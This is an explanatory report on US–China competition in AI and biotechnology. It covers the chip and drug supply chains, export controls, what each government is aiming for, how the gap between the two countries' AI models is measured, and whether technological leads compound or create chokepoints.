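# US–China competition over AI and biotechnology, and the argument for allied coordination

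## What the two countries are competing over

The United States and China are competing for the lead in artificial intelligence and biotechnology, which both governments treat as sources of wealth and military strength. Neither country makes everything it needs, so both depend on factories and laboratories in many other countries. The American government limits what Chinese organisations can buy from these supply chains. The Chinese government limits exports of some minerals and funds domestic substitutes for foreign technology. Nearly all these measures target a particular step in making a chip or a drug, so this section explains those steps first.

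### AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built to do a vast number of multiplications and additions at once. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, the American market leader, first design the chip by deciding how to arrange and connect billions of transistors, the tiny electrical switches that do the arithmetic. They use specialised software, most of it from American companies. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished design to a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan.

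The manufacturer prints the design onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, using a lithography machine, which projects a pattern of light onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, which fit more transistors into the same space. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. A factory can print finer patterns with these older machines by exposing one layer several times, but that takes longer and spoils more chips.

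Fabrication is everything done to the wafer in the factory. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it (lithography), etch away the unwanted parts, and repeat these steps for dozens of layers over roughly three months.

A processor also needs data quickly. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips connected by vertical wires, supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The last step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a finely wired base. Data-centre operators then link thousands of the finished chips together.

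They need thousands because of how AI models learn. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time as the model practises predicting text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word): two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, that comes to

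6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can sustain around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in this kind of work. One H100 would need about 2,850 years, and ten thousand sharing the work perfectly would need 104 days. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, can take much more.

Running a finished model takes far less computation per word, about two operations per parameter. But 400 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of one H100, so a single copy of the model has to be spread across a group of chips. A service with hundreds of millions of users runs many copies.

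People in the field call this processing power compute. Developers can rent it over the internet, so a company in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Malaysia. Developers can also publish a model's parameters, as many Chinese companies do. Anyone with enough hardware can then download and run this open-weight model.

### Drugs and engineered organisms

Biotechnology is a broader field than AI. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) defines emerging biotechnology as the disciplines and techniques that make it possible to engineer biology for use in medicine, farming and manufacturing.

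A new drug often starts with sequencing, in which a machine reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA. Researchers compare sequences from ill and healthy people to find a gene or protein that drives the disease. Discovery is the search for a molecule that acts on that gene or protein. Drug companies pay contract research firms to do much of this laboratory work, which includes making candidate molecules and testing them in cells and animals.

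Candidates that survive go into clinical trials. Doctors first check safety in a small group of people, then look for the right dose and signs of benefit in a larger one, then compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Most candidates fail at one of these stages. If a regulator approves the drug, a contract manufacturer may produce it. Chemists can synthesise simple drugs such as ibuprofen, but antibodies have to be made by living cells grown in steel tanks. Switching manufacturers is slow because the company must show the regulator that the new product matches the old one.

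The inventor can license the drug at almost any point. Another company pays for the right to develop or sell it in some territory, usually through payments up front and at set milestones, plus a share of sales. A drug invented in Shanghai can reach American patients this way under an American company's name.

Engineered organisms have a shorter development path. Researchers read a genome, change it with a tool such as CRISPR (which cuts DNA at a chosen spot), test the altered strain and grow it in bulk. The product may be the organism itself, as with a crop, or a chemical that the organism makes, as in biomanufacturing.

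American companies rely heavily on Chinese contractors for parts of this work. *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that 79 percent of US pharmaceutical companies depend on Chinese contract firms for manufacturing. This figure is a share of companies and does not measure how many medicines would run short if the contracts ended.

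AI and biotechnology overlap in models that work on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain. Other models work in the opposite direction. A biologist specifies a target, and the model proposes chains that might bind to it. A laboratory then orders the matching DNA, puts it into cells and tests the proteins they produce. This can shorten drug discovery, though clinical trials still take years.

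The same skill could help someone design a toxin, so protein design is a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses). The commission behind the CSIS figure, a bipartisan body that Congress set up, expects a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and warns that if China has it first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up". The commission is arguing for more funding, and its forecast is a strong claim given that each drug still has to pass its own trials, whoever designs it.

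The companies below turn up again and again in the dispute.

| Step | United States and its partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron | CXMT |
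| AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
| Gene sequencers | Illumina | MGI Tech |
| Contract research and manufacturing | Charles River, Lonza (Switzerland) | WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics |
| Drug development | Pfizer, Merck | Hengrui, Akeso |

### The tools of restriction

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign destination or person. The US Commerce Department's Entity List identifies foreign organisations that can receive controlled exports only under a licence, which the department usually refuses. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so a plant in Taiwan may need a US licence to supply a Chinese customer. Investment screening lets a government block foreign purchases of domestic companies and, in some cases, its own citizens' investments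 abroad. A procurement ban forbids government agencies, and often their contractors, to buy from particular suppliers.

These tools differ a lot in reach. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for advanced chips, covering data centres outside China that Chinese companies use. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expected the rule to affect China much more than adding a single company to the Entity List would, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

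China has export controls too. It banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

### What Washington wants

Donald Trump's first administration, which began in 2017, dropped the American hope that trade would draw China into the existing international order. It called China a "revisionist power" and put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List. In *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) credit the administration with identifying the challenge but find that it struggled to act consistently.

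*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (September 2022) set out the Biden administration's position. Earlier administrations had sought only to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers". His strategy combined protecting American technology with $52 billion for domestic chipmaking and research, efforts to attract foreign scientists, and closer work with allies. He cited the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could harm an adversary and wear down its forces over time.

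By April 2023 the emphasis had moved to supply. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) pointed out that the United States made only about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors. The aim was resilience rather than making everything at home. Sullivan also objected that China was subsidising both old and new industries, including advanced biotechnology, on a massive scale.

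Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials and conclude that the administration sought "competitive coexistence" rather than dominance. The conclusion relies on the officials' recollections of their own purpose, which Chivvis and Hsia warn may include "self-aggrandizements". It also fits poorly with the 2022 speech. The goal of getting the largest possible lead has no stopping point, and a Chinese official could reasonably have heard it as a plan to hold China back.

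The second Trump administration opens its *AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance ...". Trump writes in the preamble, which Computer Weekly quotes, that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a matter of national security. On the day of the plan's release, he also signed an order to promote exports of American AI technology, on the theory that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

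These aims also include biotechnology. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) lists five core interests abroad, one of which is that American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing should "drive the world forward". The same document rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination". The administration presumably sees no conflict, since a country can lead in technology without ruling others, but this distinction does little to reassure a country subject to the restrictions.

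The White House's latest statement, the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, is more careful. It lists AI and biotechnology among the technologies that could transform security in ways nobody can yet predict. It adds that "cooperative mutual restraint" can sometimes serve American interests, and gives the bans on biological and chemical weapons as examples.

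In practice, the administration has both loosened and tightened export controls. It stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports in 2025, then tightened controls in November 2026, days before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The Commerce Department made a point of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. According to AsiaOne, Trump told reporters that one camp wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and he called both views acceptable.

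### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government sets its economic priorities in five-year plans. The legislature passed the fifteenth, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

The strongest language in China's 15th Five-Year Plan concerns dependence on foreign suppliers. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in six priority areas, with integrated circuits listed first and biomanufacturing last, according to EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. (Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the phrase as "extraordinary measures".) The government also commits to developing high-performance AI chips, gene editing and software for designing organisms. It wants national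 spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 percent a year, and a "leading or co-leading position globally in more fields".

The government is less definite about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most mental work. It will "explore development paths" towards AGI. Trivium China calls this the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document, and reads the cautious verb as a sign that Beijing doubts whether ever larger models are the only way to reach AGI.

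Five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers still thought of themselves as catching up, according to the researcher Meicen Sun in the MIT FutureTech article. Now the state planning agency says China leads the world in AI and biomedicine, GDN Online reports. This is the government's assessment of itself, so it does not settle who leads, but the tone has changed. In the plan, China also promises to open its research programmes and facilities to scientists from around the world, so self-reliance, at least on paper, does not rule out foreign collaboration.

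Chinese leaders describe American policy as an attempt to keep their country down. In March 2023, Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", a rare direct criticism reported in The Manila Times' *Xi slams US-led 'suppression of China'* (2023). The foreign ministry uses more legal language, saying that Washington stretches the idea of national security to cover ordinary commerce and abuses export controls to protect US supremacy. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated the charge after the November 2026 rule, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

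American restrictions have given Beijing a reason to want its own suppliers, but they cannot be the only reason. The Chinese government set out to replace foreign technology in 2015, seven years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips.

### Timeline, 2015 to December 2026

In May 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covered both chips and biomedicine, and in July 2017 it set a goal of making China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Congress strengthened export controls and investment screening in August 2018. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and extended the foreign direct product rule to it a year later. Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, and in October the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands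 tightened their own equipment controls in 2023, and China began to require licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its worldwide chip rule, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The biotechnology commission reported in April 2025, the White House released its AI plan in July, and Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in October. That December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains, and Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal dealings with certain biotechnology companies. China adopted its fifteenth five-year plan in March 2026. The Commerce Department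 issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) and China Money Network report that the two leaders pledged more cooperation on AI but left the chip dispute open. Preparations for a G20 summit in Miami followed in December, ahead of a 10 January deadline for extending the trade truce.

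## What leadership means, who has it, and why it is thought to matter

A country can lead in a technology in three ways. It leads in discovery if its researchers invent the technology or build the best version of it. It leads in production if its factories produce more of it, or produce it more cheaply, than any other country's. It leads in adoption if its firms, hospitals and armed forces use it more widely or better than those of other countries. Different countries often hold these leads. American engineers at Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but Chinese factories now make more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels.

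In AI, American companies build the best models, but TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips, so neither rival leads in that part of production. Even in discovery, the indicators are mixed. China dominates AI patents and publications, according to The Next Web (2026), while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. The investment figures exclude state funding, so the true gap in spending is probably smaller.

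Adoption is harder to measure. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress, contrasts the leading American labs, which have concentrated their money on frontier models, with China, which has organised around open development and rapid deployment. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, points to "AI Plus", China's national programme to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government. Chinese factories are automating quickly. They installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, against about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But many of those robots repeat a fixed movement and use little AI.

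Developers also use Chinese models heavily. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, processing about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days. This is evidence that Chinese models are popular with developers on one platform, but it doesn't measure adoption by China, which would mean how much Chinese hospitals or factories use AI.

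### How far apart the best AI models are

The most quoted measurement comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which calls the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed". It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people type a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent.

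The percentage means very little, because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent and no vote would have changed. The 39 points do have a meaning, since they predict how often voters will prefer the higher-rated model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So voters would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. That difference is small, but it reflects what people like in a short exchange. Someone who asks for a birthday poem can't tell which model would be better at finding a flaw in a web browser. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their Arena rating by adapting to the platform, without making the model more capable in general.

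Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids votes and combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these together from the published results. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, provided that other models link their tests. To fix the units, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

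Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The scores from late 2025 show where such a number comes from. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3, a gap of 8.7. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates, so the gap was worth

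8.7 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7.5 months.

The uncertainty is large, though. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, or almost a full year of progress at that speed.

The number of months that a given gap in points represents can also change, because it depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months on average. At the older speed, 8 points would have been seven months. The two averages imply that the frontier has been moving at about 24 points a year, so a lag that has shrunk in months may be unchanged in capability. Epoch AI's comparison is between open and closed models rather than between countries, although many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

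This affects how to read the other estimates made in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports. There is also disagreement about whether the gap is growing. CAISI found that it was, while an independent index showed it roughly constant, according to The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. DeepSeek has interests of its own, but its paper does at least concede that its model is behind.

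The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a day later Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The claim had respectable evidence behind it. Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It scored 57 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 60. It also outscored Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

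British and American government testers got a very different result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking, in two tests. The first used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The testers told the model about a flaw and measured how far it could get towards an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to attack. The last step is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached this step on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

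The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

These results are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran fewer evaluations than usual, and their overall estimate of its hacking skill rests on the V8 test alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. The simulated network had no defenders, and Kimi K3 might be unusually weak at hacking compared with other tasks. Still, a result of 0 against 20 makes it hard to believe that the American lead is gone.

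Chinese models were improving quickly on the same tests. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model for hacking in June, but it reached only step 11 of the network attack.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its index to give 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't train on. It also added harder tasks, such as making changes to real software that the maintainers would accept. The gap between the top model and the top open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46. Among models whose weights were already public, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest, both with 32, according to the Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

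That same month, China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 15 percent earlier in the year to about 3 percent after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The same model family was therefore near parity in one ranking and 26 points behind the leader in another. This may be partly because Chinese developers had trained on public test questions and partly because their models are weaker at long practical tasks. The new index changed both the questions and the type of task, so its scores can't separate the two effects.

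Chinese experts describe a similar pattern. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the lag at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, says Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning, tool use and original innovation.

Taken together, the evidence puts the best Chinese models around four to eight months behind on broad tests for most of 2026, closer in conversation and simple coding, and further behind on long, difficult tasks. None of these measures covers unreleased models or adoption.

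### How close China is in biotechnology

Analysts compare countries in biotechnology by counting clinical trials, candidate drugs and licensing deals, because the field has no equivalent of the leaderboards that rank AI models. China has risen very fast on all three counts. GlobalData, a market research company, counted more than 7,100 clinical trials in China in 2024 and about 6,000 in the United States. Bloomberg's analysis of drug pipelines found that more than 1,250 new candidates from China entered development that year, close to the American total of about 1,440. According to the data company DealForma, Chinese companies were the sellers in about three in ten of the large licensing deals that big drug companies signed in 2024, compared with none five years earlier.

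Each of these counts can mislead. A trial in Shanghai may test a Swiss drug. Many Chinese candidates are improved versions of drugs that act on a target someone else discovered, but each counts the same as a wholly new idea in a pipeline total. Licensing is better evidence of quality because the buyer risks its own money, although a buyer may also choose a Chinese molecule because it is cheaper. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, usually after many years, so the 2024 pipeline is a guide to the medicines of the 2030s. Most of today's best-selling drugs still come from American and European companies. Sandra Barbosu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly concluded in *How Innovative Is China in Biotechnology?* (2024) that China was not yet ahead but was catching up quickly.

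The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranks 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. The United States comes first in all five, but the index identifies biotechnology as the field where China has the most immediate chance of overtaking it. It rates the United States as strong in genetic engineering and vaccine research, and China as strong in drug production.

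The overall ranking gives semiconductors 35 percent of the weight and biotechnology 20 percent. Other weights would change the size of the American lead over China but could not reverse it, because the United States is ahead in every part of the ranking. A more serious problem is that the biotechnology score adds discovery and production together, so a country that invents drugs it can't make could score the same as one that makes drugs invented elsewhere, even though the two would face very different problems.

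These numbers barely measure adoption. New drugs usually go on sale in the United States first, and American patients and insurers pay more for them than anyone else. If leadership means getting new medicines to people early, the United States has a larger lead than the trial counts suggest, although that lead doesn't extend to Americans who can't afford the drugs.

### The argument that a lead compounds

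People who would accept almost any sacrifice to keep the United States ahead usually rely on three premises: an early lead compounds because each success helps produce the next, the leader gains economic and military power, and a country that loses the lead will struggle to regain it. If all three hold, a lead of a few months could determine which country is stronger for decades, and a government should be willing to give up a lot for it.

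The ordinary version of the first premise is that the company with the best model earns the most money, buys the most compute and hires the best researchers, who build the next model. This surely happens to some extent. But the Chinese lag that Epoch measures has varied between four and 14 months since 2023 without steadily growing, even though American AI attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese AI in 2025. Followers also have advantages, because they can read the leader's papers, train on its models' answers, hire its former employees and skip the ideas that failed. Chinese companies have kept pace despite restricted access to chips, which suggests that these advantages are substantial.

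In the stronger version, AI itself does the research. Suppose that A(t) is the capability of the leader at time t, that better AI makes further progress faster, and that the follower goes through exactly the same stages with a delay of τ. The follower's capability is then

B(t) = A(t − τ).

Even if the delay τ stays constant, the leader's capability advantage, A(t) − A(t − τ), grows when progress speeds up. A seven-month delay equals about 8 points on Epoch's index when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and about 16 points when it rises by 28. If some capability at the top of the scale were militarily decisive, the leader would be the only one to have it for seven months.

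How fast progress can get depends on the parts of research that AI can't speed up. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster and the other 20 percent still has to wait for experiments to finish on scarce chips, research as a whole goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6 times faster.

Even an infinitely fast AI researcher would speed up research only fivefold. That is still a very large speedup, so the bottleneck weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Access also matters, because a follower that can download or rent a model nearly as good as the leader's will speed up its research too.

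In biotechnology the same loop runs much more slowly, because better models don't remove the need for laboratory work and clinical trials. Advantages there compound through experienced scientists, clinical data and nearby suppliers, which build up over many years.

### Whether power goes to the inventor or the adopter

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known challenge to the second premise in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). On the traditional account, a country gains power from new technology by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. Ding argues that the big gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses almost everywhere but take decades to spread. In his view, the country that spreads them most widely across its economy comes out ahead, whoever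 invented them.

Ding's cases are the industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new science-based chemical industry, which on the traditional account should have made it the leading economy. Instead the United States overtook everyone in productivity. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through many American industries because American colleges had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. In the later twentieth century Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding's explanation for why it never did is that computers spread faster through American business.

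A country that is weaker at inventing AI can still gain more from it by adopting it faster. In a hypothetical example, two countries each produce $10 trillion a year. The first invents an AI system that raises the output of any business using it by 20 percent, and businesses accounting for another 3 percent of its economy adopt it each year. The second gets its own system a year later, and that system raises output by only 15 percent, but businesses accounting for another 6 percent of its economy adopt it each year.

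| Year | Inventor: share of economy using AI | Inventor: extra output that year | Follower: share of economy using AI | Follower: extra output that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $60 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 3 | 9% | $180 billion | 12% | $180 billion |
| 5 | 15% | $300 billion | 24% | $360 billion |
| 10 | 30% | $600 billion | 54% | $810 billion |

The follower draws level in the third year and gains more every year after that, even though its system is worse throughout. This result depends on the inventor's system staying roughly as good as it was. By the tenth year, 30 percent of the inventor's economy uses AI, so the inventor would be ahead again if its system raised output by more than 27 percent. An inventor whose AI was improving its own successors might well manage that. Ding's theory and the compounding argument therefore differ on whether the best systems will improve faster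 than ordinary businesses can adopt them, which can be measured.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Ding's theory. Three industrial revolutions are not many cases, and one can argue about which technology mattered most in each. AI might also spread much faster than electricity did. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to rebuild the factory, while an office can start using a new model the same day, although reorganising the work around it takes longer. And if AI can do the work of the engineers who would otherwise install it, the supply of trained engineers may matter less.

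It is also unclear which country the theory favours. Ding argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, and that observers overestimate its power as a result. China's AI Plus programme is an attempt to fix this. Someone who accepts Ding's theory could therefore expect the United States to stay ahead even if it lost the lead in models, or could worry that Washington is protecting its lead in models when a lead in adoption matters more.

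Military history has a similar example. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were using carriers far better because they had trained the pilots and reorganised their fleets around them. Navies have years to copy a ship. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that a lead in software may matter sooner, because a government whose models can turn half of a list of browser flaws into working attacks could use them at once against a rival whose models can't. The advantage lasts only until the rival catches up or the defenders fix the flaws. A lead of months could matter a great deal here even if it makes no visible difference to economic growth.

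### Whether a country can regain a lost lead

In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology told Congress in its main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, that the United States had to act within three years or risk falling behind China and perhaps never recovering. That deadline would fall in spring 2028.

The figures for trials and licensing support the commission's sense of urgency, but not its specific deadline of three years. A drug that enters trials in 2028 will probably reach patients in the mid-2030s, so nobody could tell in 2028 that the United States had passed a point of no return. The deadline is best read as a judgement about how soon Congress should act.

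China's rise is evidence that a lagging country can recover. In 2015 its drug regulator had a backlog of more than 20,000 applications. The government hired more reviewers, adopted international standards and, from 2018, allowed a clinical trial to begin if the regulator had raised no objection within 60 working days. By 2025, China was running more trials than the United States. The United States, with its universities and investors, might also be able to recover if it fell behind.

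Semiconductors provide evidence both for and against the third premise. Japanese companies overtook American ones in worldwide chip sales in the 1980s, but American companies regained the lead by 1993, mostly by moving into processors and chip design and leaving much of the memory business to others. Manufacturing was harder to recover, and the CHIPS and Science Act is an attempt to bring some of it back. A laboratory can change direction with a new idea and some money, but a factory needs suppliers, experienced technicians and customers willing to switch from a plant that already works. The premise is therefore more convincing for production than for discovery. In biotechnology, that would make losing contract manufacturing more worrying than a bad year for new drug candidates.

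### When the other side's gain is a loss

Whether a Chinese advance is bad for the United States depends partly on whether the American government is trying to maximise absolute gains, which make a country better off than it was before, or relative gains, which make it better off compared with a rival. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states which feel insecure will ask of any bargain "Who will gain more?", because the other side might use a larger share to harm them.

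The cancer drug ivonescimab is a good test of which country leads in biotechnology. Scientists at Akeso, a company in Guangdong province, designed the antibody to block two proteins, one that helps tumours evade the immune system and one that helps them grow blood vessels. In December 2022 Akeso licensed the rights for the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan to Summit Therapeutics, an American company, for $500 million up front, up to $4.5 billion more if the drug met certain goals, and a share of sales. Akeso then ran a trial with 398 lung cancer patients. The cancer typically went 11.1 months without growing in patients on ivonescimab, compared with 5.8 months in patients on Keytruda, the best-selling drug of the American company Merck. American doctors had good reason to want a larger international trial, because all of the patients were in China and delaying a cancer's growth doesn't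 always lengthen a patient's life.

If the drug works as well as it did in China, both countries gain in absolute terms. Akeso earns money, Summit has a product to sell, and American patients get a better treatment. Merck loses sales, as companies normally do when a competitor makes a better drug.

The same deal looks worse if what matters is America's position relative to China's. Akeso can spend the $500 million on laboratories and scientists, which strengthens China's position in discovery, and the next American company that wants such a drug may find the best ones only in China. Whether this should worry the US government depends on what China could do with the advantage. A cancer drug has almost no military use, and stopping the licence would have denied American patients a possible treatment just to keep some income from a Chinese company. An AI model that can break into computer networks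 is different, because any improvement in one country's model makes the other country less secure. Contract manufacturing falls in between, because it makes drugs cheaper for Americans in normal times, but a Chinese government could threaten to withhold supplies in a crisis.

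## Chokepoints and who can use them

A threat to withhold supplies only works if the customer can't easily buy elsewhere. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that meets four tests:

1. Few suppliers: a handful of companies, or one country, make nearly all of the product.
2. No close substitute: nothing else does the job nearly as well at a bearable price.
3. Long replacement time: a new supplier would need years to start production, and customers' stocks would run out first.
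4. A government able to order the cut-off: the suppliers are under the authority of a government, or of a few governments that agree, with the laws and officials to stop sales.

A large market share meets only the first test. China dominates the production of solar panels, but installed panels keep working for about 25 years. If China stopped exporting panels, other countries would build fewer solar farms for a while, but they would not lose their existing electricity supply. A supplier with a much smaller share can be harder to do without if its competitors' factories are already running at full capacity.

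### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how ordinary business creates chokepoints that governments later use. Companies save money by connecting to whoever already has the most connections, so trade and information end up flowing through a few hubs. Banks, for example, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that European and American banks set up in 1973 to replace the telegram and telex. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A bank can't easily switch to another system, because the other banks would have to switch too.

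A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Cutting an adversary off requires suitable laws as well as the right location. Much of the world's internet traffic runs through the United States, and American agencies can collect information from it, but they have no legal power to disconnect another country. Where several governments share control of the hubs, they have to act together.

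Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a hub from two older kinds of economic power. A country with a huge domestic market can demand concessions from foreign companies that want to sell there, and a country that is another's only supplier of a good can put pressure on that customer. Control of a hub reaches further because it affects dealings between third parties. It also contradicts the hopeful view of the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs developed.

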